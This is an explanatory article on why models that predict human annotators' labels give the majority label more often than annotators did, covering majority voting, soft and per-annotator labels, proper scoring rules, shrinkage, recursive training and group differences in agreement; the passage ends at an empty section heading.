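# Regression toward the modal judgment when models predict human annotators' labels

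## How annotators' labels become something a model predicts

Data annotation means labeling examples so that a machine-learning model can learn to supply the labels itself. A website that wants to filter abusive comments might pay people to mark several thousand comments as toxic or not toxic. Each comment is an item, and each person who labels it is an annotator. The website then uses the labels to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories. More recently, researchers have also asked general-purpose language models such as GPT-4 to predict how annotators or opinion survey respondents would answer.

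Annotators who read the same text often disagree, and models that predict their labels tend to give the most common label more often than the annotators did. This happens partly because of the models and partly because of how the labels are processed before they reach a model. To show both causes, this section follows a single comment from the annotators to the finished classifier.

### One comment and five annotators

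Suppose five annotators read the comment "Anyone who voted for this bridge is a moron." Three label it "not toxic" and two label it "toxic." The comment is a contested item, meaning that the annotators did not all give it the same label. The modal judgment is the most common label, here "not toxic," and the two who chose "toxic" are dissenting annotators.

The dataset's creators then count the votes and label the comment "not toxic". This is the majority label, or hard label (many papers call it the gold label or the ground truth). Developers train a classifier on thousands of comments labeled this way, then use it to label comments that no annotator has read. The bridge comment has the same label as a comment that all five annotators judged not toxic, so the training data contains no record of the disagreement.

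*Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification* (Xu, Theune and Braun, 2024) uses a hate-speech dataset of 100,000 tweets, each labelled by five annotators drawn at random from a panel of twenty. The Gab Hate Corpus has 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each labelled by at least three annotators. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) prints some of the corpus's contested posts, including one that asks whether the Democrats are guilty of treason. A quarter of that post's annotators called it hate speech, and its majority label is "Not-Hate".

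The count also depends on which annotators labeled the item. If twelve people on a panel of twenty would call the bridge comment not toxic and eight would call it toxic, five annotators drawn at random will produce a "toxic" majority about 30 percent of the time. Two nearly identical comments can therefore enter the training file with opposite labels. Davani and colleagues argue that such inconsistencies add noise to training, while the file loses the regularities in each annotator's own labels.

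### Why datasets keep one label

Counting votes makes sense if every item has one correct label and annotators sometimes miss it. A small dataset could rely on a single expert. According to *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021), larger datasets typically had two or three experts label each item, then settled on one gold label through adjudication. Experts were too expensive for the largest projects, which turned to crowdsourcing, where many people, mostly non-experts, label items for small payments. Whichever method they used, most projects assumed that each item had a single preferred interpretation.

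The statistical form of that assumption comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate each observer's error rate in compiling patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. Their method starts with a guess at the true responses, estimates each observer's error rates from that guess, revises the responses using those rates, and repeats until the estimates converge.

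Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), give a small worked example. Call the annotators Ana, Ben and Cho. Category 1 is the true answer for 20 percent of items and category 2 for the other 80 percent. Ana and Ben vote for category 1 and Cho votes for category 2, so a simple count yields category 1. But Ana wrongly reports category 1 on 40 percent of the items that belong in category 2, and Ben does so on 30 percent, whereas Cho rarely reports category 2 by mistake. Multiplying each category's frequency by the chance of the three votes gives:

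- category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- category 2: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

Rescaled to add up to one, these become 0.11 and 0.89. The outvoted annotator was probably right, which a simple count could not show. The 0.89 is the model's confidence that category 2 is the single true label, not the share of people who would choose it. For the bridge comment, the model can only conclude that either the two dissenting annotators made an error or the other three did.

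In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) listed seven myths about human annotation, starting with "one truth" and "disagreement is bad". Their examples come from medical text, where one might expect taste to matter little. When annotators were asked what relation a sentence expressed between gadolinium agents and the disease nephrogenic systemic fibrosis, some chose "cause" and others chose "side effect". Both readings seem reasonable.

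The amount of disagreement also varied with the wording. Annotators agreed completely about a sentence that names antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus. They split over a sentence reporting that people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply, where the reader has to infer that antibiotics treat the disease. Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain this difference. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), from the same line of work, calls the result of majority voting "artificial data" that fails to reflect the ambiguity in the material.

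Sometimes the categories themselves cause disagreement. Uma and colleagues describe the LabelMe image collection, whose eight scene categories include "street", "inside city" and "tall building". One picture has the gold label "street", although every annotator who saw it chose "inside city". Merging the eight categories into three broader ones raises the rate at which the majority label matches the gold label from 77 to 95 percent.

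Plank's *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators' labels. She preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold, and she distinguished it from error, such as a lapse of attention. On her account, the majority vote, or mode, suits a question like whether an image contains a bird, but often not whether a comment is toxic.

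Some disagreements are annotation errors. Uma and colleagues cite analyses that attribute 15 percent of the disagreements in one annotation project to error, and 25 percent in another. The critics' argument still holds if enough dissenting votes are considered judgments that discarding them all would lose information about what people think.

### What a model can train on

Someone who wants to keep the split among annotators can include it in the training target. A loss function compares the model's prediction with the target and returns one number, a penalty. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal settings to lower the total penalty. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, also called log loss, which grows as the model gives less probability to the label in the target.

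For the bridge comment there are three common targets:

| Target | Entry for the comment | What the model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label (hard label) | not toxic | which label wins the vote |
| Soft label | not toxic 0.6, toxic 0.4 | the share of annotators behind each label |
| Individual labels | Annotators 1, 3 and 4: not toxic; annotators 2 and 5: toxic | what each annotator would say |

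*Beyond Black & White* (Fornaciari, Uma and colleagues, 2021) defines a soft label as a probability distribution over the annotators' labels. The penalty on the bridge comment is lowest when the model puts all its probability on "not toxic" if it is scored against the hard label, or 0.6 on "not toxic" and 0.4 on "toxic" if it is scored against the soft label.

The difference persists when the model trains on many similar comments. For the panel that splits twelve to eight, majority labels would pull the model's probability for "toxic" toward 0.30, because that is how often five random annotators produce a "toxic" majority. Soft labels would pull it toward 0.40, the share of the panel that considers the comment toxic. The hard-label model's probabilities therefore underrepresent dissent even before they are converted into a label.

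A per-annotator model predicts each annotator's own label. Its data form a grid with a row for every item and a column for every annotator, and most cells are empty. In the Gab corpus, for example, 18 annotators labeled the posts, but the average post has about three labels. Davani and colleagues compared three designs. The first trains a separate classifier for each annotator. The second trains a single classifier with one yes-or-no output per annotator. The third, which worked best for them, shares most of its layers across annotators and adds a small final layer for each person. The second and third designs compute the loss only from cells that contain a label.

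The number of annotators can be far larger. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2022) treated some 13,000 Reddit users as annotators, who had given 210,000 verdicts on whether the author of a post had behaved badly. The model estimates the probability of a verdict given the post, the annotator, and the annotator's other comments. Using a separate output for each person scales badly to thousands of people. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 120 works, describes an alternative in which the model represents each annotator as an embedding, a point in a learned space where annotators who label alike can be close together.

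### From probabilities to an answer

Whatever the target, a classifier first outputs a set of probabilities, such as 0.6 for "not toxic" and 0.4 for "toxic". A further step, the readout, turns these into a label. The usual readout picks the most probable option, so it returns "not toxic" for every comment with these probabilities, even when the probabilities are exactly right.

Researchers who train models on more than a single label per item often still reduce the predictions to one label. Xu and colleagues point out that earlier methods produced soft labels and then reduced them to single labels as final predictions. Davani and colleagues take a majority vote over the labels predicted for each annotator when they compare their per-annotator models with an ordinary classifier.

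There are more ways to get a prediction from a language model. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so a researcher can pose a question with lettered options and compare the probabilities of "A" and "B". Asking the same question many times and tallying the answers estimates the same probabilities, as long as the sampling settings don't change them. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares using token probabilities with having the model write a sequence of thirty answers in one output and with having it state percentages directly.

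In the first experiment, the prompt gave the model a biased coin's probability of heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's token probabilities were far from the probability in the prompt, but the proportion of heads in its thirty-flip strings and the percentages it stated were much closer.

The researchers then had models predict how particular groups of people answered questions about politics, values and books. They scored each prediction by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and real shares of each answer. Zero is a perfect match, and a prediction of "100 percent not toxic" for the bridge comment would score 0.4. GPT-4's stated percentages averaged 0.229. Its token probabilities averaged 0.550, worse than the 0.363 from giving every option an equal share.

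Token probabilities are usually much more concentrated on a few answers than people's real opinions are. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) also notes this, and uses stated percentages for its own measurements. A researcher who looks only at token probabilities may conclude that a model cannot represent how people differ, even when the same model can describe the split tolerably well.

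### Less dissent than people gave

The claim examined here is that predicted labels contain less dissent than the labels people gave the same items. Two of the five annotators dissented on the bridge comment by labeling it "toxic". If a model predicts "not toxic" for all five annotators, dissent falls from 40 percent to zero. If it predicts "toxic" for one of them, dissent falls to 20 percent. The claim concerns only the amount of dissent, and a model could reproduce the right amount but attribute it to the wrong people.

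When a model predicts annotators' labels, its predictions are less spread out than the labels. This differs from regression toward the mean, in which people who score very high on one test tend to score nearer the average on the next, partly because luck helped them the first time. The group's scores can be just as spread out on the second test, with other people at the extremes.

The direction of the pull can also differ. Suppose the annotators had rated the comment from 1 to 5, and three chose 1 while two chose 5. The modal judgment is 1, and the mean is 2.6. A model that minimizes squared error would tend toward 2.6, so it would also lose the spread of the ratings, but its prediction would be a moderate rating that none of the five gave.

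The effect has no settled name. Some papers call it homogenization, meaning that predicted answers vary less across people than real answers do. Other names are majority alignment and mode collapse. "Mode collapse" comes from work on image generators that keep producing the same few kinds of picture. In a passage on the risks of replacing human annotators, Xu and Jurgens write that language models' judgments "compress human disagreement".

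## A worked case: seventy annotators against thirty

Suppose 100 annotators read each of several thousand comments, and for every comment, 70 call it acceptable and 30 call it toxic. Nothing in the wording distinguishes these comments from one another, so a model that sees only the text has to make the same prediction for all of them. No real dataset is this tidy, but the fixed split makes it easy to calculate how much dissent each way of training or answering removes.

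The arithmetic assumes that each label is an independent draw with a 70 percent chance of being "acceptable", that there are enough comments for luck to average out, and that the model can output any probability. At first, the model also has no information about the annotators.

### Giving a single answer

Start with a model that must name one label for each annotator and earns a point whenever the two match. Let q be the probability that the model answers "acceptable". Model and annotator both say "acceptable" with probability 0.7q, and both say "toxic" with probability 0.3(1 − q). The chance of a match is therefore

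0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

Expected agreement with the labels rises with q and is highest at q = 1, where the model always answers "acceptable" and matches 70 percent of them. Answering in proportion to the split, with q = 0.7, gives 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58.

Li, Li and Qiu (2025) prove in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* that the result holds for any number of options. If the options have shares p₁, p₂, …, with p₁ the largest, and the model picks them with probabilities q₁, q₂, …, the expected match rate is p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …. Replacing every share with p₁ cannot lower this sum, and because the q's add up to one, the new sum is exactly p₁. No policy can therefore have an expected match rate above p₁, and always giving the modal answer achieves it. They offer this as a possible reason why simulated survey respondents vary too little.

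Psychologists have studied the two-option case in experiments where people choose between a button that pays off on 70 percent of trials and one that pays off on 30 percent. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* gives the same two figures, 70 percent for always pressing the better button and 58 percent for dividing the presses in proportion, a strategy called probability matching. Psychologists have long debated why anyone would use it, since it looks irrational.

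For someone predicting annotators, the one merit of proportional answering is that it keeps predicted dissent at 30 percent. Always answering "acceptable" reduces predicted dissent to zero, and all 30 of its errors fall on the dissenting annotators. Proportional answering makes 42 errors, 21 for the majority and 21 for the dissenters, because it assigns the "toxic" answers to people at random. Only 9 of the 30 dissenting annotators get the right label by chance.

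Accuracy is also a poor check on a model's probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. Accuracy, which they call the zero-one score, is proper but not strictly proper. It depends only on which option has the highest probability, so a model that puts 0.51 on "acceptable" scores the same as one that puts 0.99 on it, and a developer who chooses between them by accuracy alone could pick either.

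A small change to the score can reward the model for overstating the probability of the majority label. Suppose the reward is the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual label. The expected reward is again 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is highest when q = 1. Gneiting and Raftery call this the linear score and point out that it pushes forecasts too high at the modes. A training method that samples an answer and rewards it for matching one annotator's label maximizes the same expression, which is one way post-training could narrow a language model's answers.

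### Log loss on majority labels

Most classifiers train on log loss instead. If the model gives "acceptable" probability q, the penalty is −ln q when the label in the training file is "acceptable" and −ln(1 − q) when it is "toxic". Write f for the share of training labels that are "acceptable". The average penalty is

−f ln q − (1 − f) ln(1 − q)

The slope of the average penalty, −f/q + (1 − f)/(1 − q), is negative when q is below f, zero at q = f, and positive when q is above f. The average penalty is therefore lowest at q = f, so the model learns whatever frequency the training file contains.

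If the dataset's creators send each comment to three random annotators and keep the majority label, that frequency is no longer 0.70. All three annotators say "acceptable" with probability 0.343, and exactly two of them do so with probability 0.441. The majority label is "acceptable" for 78.4 percent of the comments, and the model learns 0.784. Larger panels move the figure further:

| Annotators per comment | Majority labels that are "acceptable" | Majority labels that are "toxic" |
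|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 16.3% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 12.6% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 9.9% |

Adding a fourth annotator and settling ties with a coin flip leaves the figure at 78.4 percent. Drawing five different people from a group of 100 gives 84.2 percent instead of 83.7.

Paying for more annotators makes it more certain which side is larger, but the training file then gives a less accurate estimate of the smaller side's size.

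Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, prove a version of this for items with many different splits. In their main model, every annotator applies the same linear rule to an item's features to set the odds of each label. A logistic regression fitted to every annotator's label recovers the rule. A regression fitted to majority labels gets the relative weights right but makes them all too large, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of annotators. Its probabilities then match the chance that a panel's majority, rather than a single annotator, gives the more likely label. The 70–30 comments show the same inflation. The natural logarithm of the odds is 0.85 for a single annotator, 1.29 for a panel of three and 1.64 for a panel of five, which is nearly double the single-annotator value.

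Voting also discards information. When annotators clearly favor one label for an item, a large panel's majority vote almost always comes out the same, so only items that divide people nearly evenly help locate the boundary between the labels. In experiments on two real datasets and one partly synthetic one, Cheng and colleagues found that models trained on majority labels gave miscalibrated probabilities and classified less accurately.

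They also found a good argument for majority voting. Their result in favor of using every label assumes that the model correctly describes how annotators label items. When it doesn't, for example because some annotators are more erratic than others, a model trained on every label eventually stops getting better at classification as annotators are added, while one trained on majority labels keeps improving slowly. For a developer who only needs to know which label most people would choose, that robustness may matter more than accurate probabilities.

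The figure of 0.837 also depends on annotators splitting 70 to 30 on every comment. Suppose instead that they split 90 to 10 on half the comments and evenly on the other half, and the model cannot tell which are which. The overall share of "acceptable" is still 70 percent. A panel of five returns "acceptable" for 99.1 percent of the lopsided comments and 50 percent of the even ones, so the model learns 0.746. If annotators were unanimous on every comment and found 70 percent of comments acceptable, taking the majority vote would leave that share unchanged. The distortion comes from disagreement over the same comment, so it is small in datasets with little such disagreement.

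Someone who believes that each comment has one correct label can read the same 0.837 more favorably. If a comment is acceptable and each annotator labels it correctly 70 percent of the time, 0.837 is the chance that the majority vote of a panel of five is correct, and voting has removed errors rather than opinions. On that view, the raw vote shares understate how likely the winning label is to be correct. If the two labels were equally likely to be correct before the vote, a three-to-two vote gives the winner a 70 percent chance of being correct, though its vote share is only 60 percent.

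This explains why two findings that seem to conflict can both be true. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) examined 39 human-labeled datasets and found majority voting underconfident. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024), on hate speech, warns that majority voting can make a model's confidence unjustifiably high. The first finding concerns confidence that a label is correct, while the second concerns how annotators divide.

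### Log loss on every annotator's label

If the developers keep all the individual labels, f is 0.70 and the model learns 0.70. Soft labels give the same result, because the average of seventy penalties of −ln q and thirty of −ln(1 − q) is exactly the log loss against a soft label of 0.7 and 0.3. If only five people label each comment, each soft label must be a multiple of 0.2, but the soft labels still average 0.70 over many comments.

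The penalty for straying from 0.70 is easy to compute:

| Probability given to "acceptable" | Average log loss on individual labels |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.837 | 0.669 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

As the probability assigned to the majority label approaches 1, the average penalty grows without limit, because the model gives almost no probability to the label that 30 percent of the annotators chose. Training with this penalty therefore strongly pushes the model to keep some probability on the minority label.

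Log loss is strictly proper, and the argument holds for any number of options. A forecast's expected log loss exceeds the lowest possible value by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the forecast is from the true distribution and is zero only when the two are identical. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to meteorology, where Glenn Brier in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. He chose the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome coded as 0 or 1. This score is also strictly proper, and a forecast of 0.70 minimizes its expected value here too.

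Waghmare and Ziegel extend the result to models that make a different forecast for each input. A strictly proper score has its lowest expected value when the model gives the right distribution for every kind of input, just as squared error is lowest when the model gives the right average. They add that, in a certain sense, no other loss reliably does this. Their guarantee applies to the expected score, and with limited data different proper scores can favor different models.

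*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) gives a common account of how classifiers come to reflect the majority, and part of it needs correcting. It says that dataset creators discard minority labels when they count votes, and that even if they keep every label, the training algorithm minimizes its loss by predicting accurately for the largest group. The second cause applies if the loss counts matches or if the model has to return one answer for everybody, but not if the model is trained with log loss on individual labels, because siding entirely with the 70 would then give it the worst possible loss.

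The mathematical guarantee covers only a model that is free to output the true probabilities, and real models are less flexible. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) require only that no simple, smooth adjustment to the model's outputs would reduce its loss by much. They prove that a model meeting this condition is close to calibrated, meaning that among the comments to which it gives 0.70, about 70 percent of the labels are "acceptable". A model that outputs 0.837 for the 70–30 comments does not meet the condition, since changing every 0.837 to 0.70 would reduce its loss from 0.669 to 0.611. Błasiok and colleagues think it plausible that well-trained neural networks meet it.

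However, a model can be perfectly calibrated and still be wrong about the split on every comment. This happens when it cannot distinguish the 90–10 comments from the evenly divided ones and gives both 0.70.

With individual or soft labels, the 70–30 model keeps all the information about dissent, and any loss occurs when its prediction is turned into a single label. Always choosing the most probable label reduces predicted dissent to zero, while sampling keeps it at 30 percent but lowers agreement with individual annotators to 58 percent. The website can avoid both losses by reporting that about 30 percent of annotators would object, provided that whoever uses the prediction can work with a percentage.

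If a model is trained on five-person majorities, changing the readout does not recover the original 30 percent "toxic". Sampling and reporting the percentage both give 16.3 percent. Someone who knew the panel size and was sure that every comment had the same split could work backward from 0.837 to 0.70, but real datasets rarely allow this.

### Ratings on a scale

Many projects ask for a rating instead of a yes or no. Suppose the annotators rate the same comments from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very toxic), and 70 give 0 while 30 give 4. If a model outputs a single number x, its average squared error is 0.7x² + 0.3(x − 4)². The slope is 2x − 2.4, so the error is lowest at x = 1.2, the mean rating, which no annotator gave.

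A different way of measuring error favors a different answer:

| Predicted rating | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mode and median) | 4.80 | 1.20 | 70% |
| 1.2 (mean) | 3.36 | 1.68 | 0% |
| 4 | 11.20 | 2.80 | 30% |

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains that the best prediction is the mean under squared error and the median under absolute error. Here the median happens to equal the mode. If 40 annotators gave 0, 30 gave 3 and 30 gave 4, the mode would be 0, the median 3 and the mean 2.1, so three well-trained models could give very different predictions for the same annotators.

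Gneiting warns that asking for "a forecast" without saying which statistic is wanted, such as the mean or the median, makes evaluation close to meaningless. In his simulation of a volatile asset price, one forecaster knew the process that generated the data and always predicted its true mean, while another predicted 0.05 every day. The second forecaster had slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) but much higher squared error (7.61 against 5.07). Similarly, a toxicity model that rates every comment 0 would beat one that correctly predicts the mean if researchers compared them by mean absolute error.

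The prediction of 1.2 reflects the dissenting annotators, since it would be 0 without them, but it doesn't show how they disagreed. Eighty annotators who gave 1 and twenty who gave 2 would also average 1.2, and a moderator might reasonably treat a mildly irritating comment differently from one that a large minority finds extremely toxic. With yes-or-no labels, squared error doesn't lose this information, because the mean is the share of "toxic" answers. On a longer scale, a model has to predict the share of annotators choosing each rating to preserve it.

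### Why predictions for individuals vary less than labels

So far the model has had no information about who is labeling. Per-annotator models have that information, but they restore only the part of the missing variation that they can explain.

Code "toxic" as 1 and "acceptable" as 0. The variance of labels that are "toxic" 30 percent of the time is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Now let the model predict, for each annotator and comment, the share of "toxic" labels among all cases that look the same to it. What is left over, the label minus the prediction, averages zero within every set of cases that look alike, so it has no correlation with the prediction. The variances of uncorrelated quantities add up, which gives the law of total variance:

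variance of labels = variance of predictions + average variance of labels among cases that look alike

The variance of the predictions is therefore smaller than the variance of the labels by exactly the part that the model cannot explain. A model given only the text has the same input in every case, so it predicts 0.30 each time. Its predictions have no variance, and the labels' entire variance of 0.21 is unexplained.

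Suppose the model then gets information that divides the annotators into a strict group of 40, who call these comments toxic 60 percent of the time, and a lenient group of 60, who do so 10 percent of the time. The overall share is still 30 percent. The model now predicts 0.6 or 0.1, and the variance of its predictions is 0.06. The remaining 0.15 of the labels' total variance of 0.21 comes from disagreement within the groups. Even with this information, the predictions have less than a third of the variance of the labels. The two variances would be equal only if the model had enough information to predict every label with certainty.

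The law applies to predicted probabilities, and taking the most probable label can break the pattern. In this example, doing so predicts "toxic" for all 40 strict annotators and "acceptable" for all 60 lenient ones. Agreement with individual labels rises from 70 to 78 percent, and the predicted share of "toxic" rises from 30 to 40 percent, so there is more predicted dissent overall. But the predictions lose the disagreement within each group and are wrong for the 16 strict annotators who would have accepted the comment and the 6 lenient ones who would have objected. They also show a gap of 100 percentage points between the groups' "toxic" rates, when the actual gap is 50.

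### An annotator the model has barely seen

A per-annotator model has to estimate each person's habits from that person's labels, and it may have only a few. Suppose the annotators as a group call these comments toxic 30 percent of the time, while one annotator, Dee, does so 80 percent of the time. If the model has no labels from Dee, the sensible estimate for her is the group's 30 percent. As it gets more of her labels, its estimate should move toward the rate in those labels.

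A standard way of doing this, known as shrinkage, is to treat the pool as if it were a fixed number of labels that Dee had already given. If the pool counts for ten labels, three of them "toxic", then

estimate = (3 + Dee's "toxic" labels) / (10 + all of Dee's labels)

If Dee labels at her usual rate of 80 percent "toxic", four of her first five labels are "toxic" and the estimate is 7/15, or 0.467. After twenty labels, sixteen of them "toxic", it is 19/30, or 0.633. The estimate passes one half at the seventh label. Until then, a model that returns the most probable label predicts that Dee will agree with the majority, although she disagrees with it four times out of five.

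With so few labels, the estimate depends partly on luck. After five labels, it is above one half only if all five are "toxic", which happens for about a third of annotators like Dee. After twenty labels, it is above one half for about 97 percent of them. For comparison, the Reddit users in Plepi and colleagues' data gave an average of about 16 verdicts each, spread over every kind of dispute.

Shrinkage toward the pool improves the average prediction. A model that used only Dee's own labels would have to predict 0 or 100 percent after her first one, and across all annotators such predictions would be much worse. But shrinkage makes predictions worse for unusual annotators with few labels.

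How strong the pull should be depends on how much annotators differ. In the usual mathematical form of this method, a weight of ten labels implies that about 9 percent of annotators call most of these comments toxic, and that only about 3 in 10,000 are as strict as Dee. If the pool instead had 70 people who always accept such comments and 30 who always object, a single label would show which group someone belonged to, and a model that accounted for the two groups would need no shrinkage after that. Neural per-annotator models have no explicit weight, but sharing layers between annotators can have a similar effect, because the model uses other people's labels to fill in what it hasn't learned about a person.

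### A second round

Developers sometimes use a trained model to label new data, then train another model on the result. Suppose they replace the annotators with the classifier that learned 0.837 from five-person majorities. For each new comment, they sample five labels from its probabilities and keep the majority. The chance that at least three of the five are "acceptable" is 0.967, so a second model learns that probability. A third round gives 0.9996. The share of "toxic" falls from 30 percent among the annotators to 16.3 percent in the first model, 3.3 percent in the second, and 0.04 percent in the third.

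This looks like model collapse, the best-known kind of loss from training models on the output of other models, but it has a different cause. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) identifies three sources of error that build up over repeated rounds of training. The main one is that each round uses a finite sample, and the other two are limits on what a model can represent and on how well training works. The paper isolates the effect of sampling with a model that copies the frequencies in its training data perfectly. Rare answers are sometimes missing from a sample, and a missing answer can never return, so after enough rounds only one answer remains. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls this endpoint "total collapse".

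Finite sampling does not favor the majority answer. Shumailov and colleagues show that the chance of a given answer ending up as the only one left equals its original share. If many developers each started from the 70–30 split and repeatedly trained on sampled labels without voting, about 30 percent of them would eventually have a model that labeled every comment toxic. Averaged over all the developers, the share of "toxic" labels would stay at 30 percent in every round. Majority voting, by contrast, moves every developer's model toward "not toxic".

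Voting also reduces the variance of the labels much faster than finite sampling does. With 100 sampled labels per round, sampling reduces the variance by an average of 1 percent per round, so halving it takes 69 rounds. With 10,000 labels, it takes about 6,900 rounds. Voting in panels of five cuts the variance by 35 percent in the first round, from 0.210 to 0.136, and a larger dataset does not prevent this. Sampling mainly removes rare answers. An answer with a 1 percent share has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of 100, while the chance of losing one with a 30 percent share is negligible. Voting, however, can nearly eliminate a view held by 30 percent of people within two rounds.

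Experiments on real language models can mix the two effects. Shumailov and colleagues trained successive generations of a small model, OPT-125m, each on text generated by the one before, and later generations produced more of the text to which the original model assigned high probability. They generated the training text with beam search, a readout that looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, so some of the narrowing may have come from beam search. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) also notes that cutting off unlikely outputs, or changing the sampling temperature, biases the data that a model generates for its successor.

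The remedies differ too. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports proofs that variance inevitably collapses when synthetic data completely replace real data in each round, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes a similar failure when the sample size stays fixed. Developers can slow or prevent this by adding fresh human data or keeping the data from earlier rounds. In Shumailov and colleagues' experiment, keeping a random 10 percent of the original text led to only minor degradation. Fresh human labels would also restore the 30 percent of answers that were "toxic" to the comment data, but only if the developers kept them as individual or soft labels. If they kept only the majority vote of five new annotators, the next model would again learn a 0.837 probability of "not toxic".

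## Which annotators the majority label leaves out, and how standard scores hide it

If 30 of 100 annotators call each comment toxic, majority voting discards 30 votes per comment, whether they come from the same 30 people every time or a different 30 for each comment. If the same 30 people are outvoted every time, the finished dataset contains none of their judgments. If the 30 change from comment to comment, everyone is outvoted about 30 percent of the time, and the majority label represents each person about equally well. The soft label is 0.7 non-toxic and 0.3 toxic in both cases, so telling them apart requires a record of who gave which label.

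### Agreement with the majority, annotator by annotator

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, compared the majority labels in three datasets with each annotator's own labels on the texts that person had read. The first dataset was the Gab Hate Corpus, which had 18 annotators. In the second, 1,481 annotators judged the sentiment of 14,071 texts, and the researchers reduced these judgments to positive or negative. In the third, 82 annotators marked the emotions in 58,011 texts. The researchers treated anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise as six separate yes-or-no tasks and made the comparison for each one.

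Their measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects raw agreement for the agreement that luck would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction matters most for rare labels. Suppose the majority marks 50 of 1,000 texts as expressing disgust, an annotator also marks 50, and 15 texts are on both lists. The annotator and the majority agree on 930 texts, or 93 percent. But two people who each marked 5 percent of the texts at random would agree on about 90.5 percent, so kappa is only 0.26.

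Most annotators agreed with the majority label at about the same rate for joy, and to some extent for sadness. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. About a third of the sentiment annotators, more than 450 people, also had very low agreement.

These kappas probably overstate how well the majority label represents individual annotators, because the majority appears to include the annotator's own vote. Three people labeling texts by coin toss would each match their panel's majority 75 percent of the time, for a kappa of 0.5. With four people and ties settled at random, kappa would be 0.375. The sentiment texts have about four labels each, and their average kappas of around 0.4 are barely higher.

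Chance also affects the count of 450. The average sentiment annotator labeled only 40 texts, so some would have had a low kappa even if everyone shared the majority's views equally. The result for disgust is more reliable because the emotion annotators labeled about 2,600 texts each, though its reliability also depends on how many texts expressed disgust.

### Differences between groups

The sentiment dataset also records the annotators' race, gender and politics. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Moderates averaged 0.42, conservatives 0.40 and liberals 0.38, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women. They left out groups with fewer than 50 annotators.

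The racial gap of 0.05 is small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation is 0.26 or 0.27. An annotator's race is therefore a poor predictor of whether the majority label represents that person. The test for racial differences has 2,387 degrees of freedom, which implies about 2,390 scores, but the dataset has only 1,481 annotators. If some annotators were counted more than once, the evidence for a gap is weaker than it looks.

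With larger panels, researchers can see what a group objects to. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied 350 chatbot conversations. For each one, 123 annotators judged whether the chatbot's response was safe. The researchers used a language model to tag the conversations with features such as "model: changing the subject". They then fitted a short list of rules to the labels of each annotator or group. Each rule is a combination of features that predicts "unsafe". Comparing two groups' lists shows which combinations only one group objects to.

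In one conversation, the user argues that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot kindly talks about the wonders of nature and asks whether the user has seen Mount Everest. Millennial annotators considered this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. The rule that distinguished the millennials' judgments combines a false claim presented as true, a kind chatbot and a change of subject.

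Oesterling and colleagues compared each group's rules with rules fitted to the overall majority vote. Most groups had rules that picked out conversations the group called unsafe but the majority called safe. A model trained on the majority labels would learn that these conversations are safe. The groups whose own rules explained the least of their disagreement with the majority were women, white annotators, people with college degrees and Generation Z. Each was the largest group in its category, so the majority's rules already resembled theirs.

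The method misses two kinds of disagreement. Each group's label was the majority vote within that group, so a millennial who accepted the Everest reply is outvoted again. The rules can also count only toward "unsafe", so the comparison can show where the majority label overrides stricter groups, but not where it overrides more lenient ones.

### From the labels to the predictions

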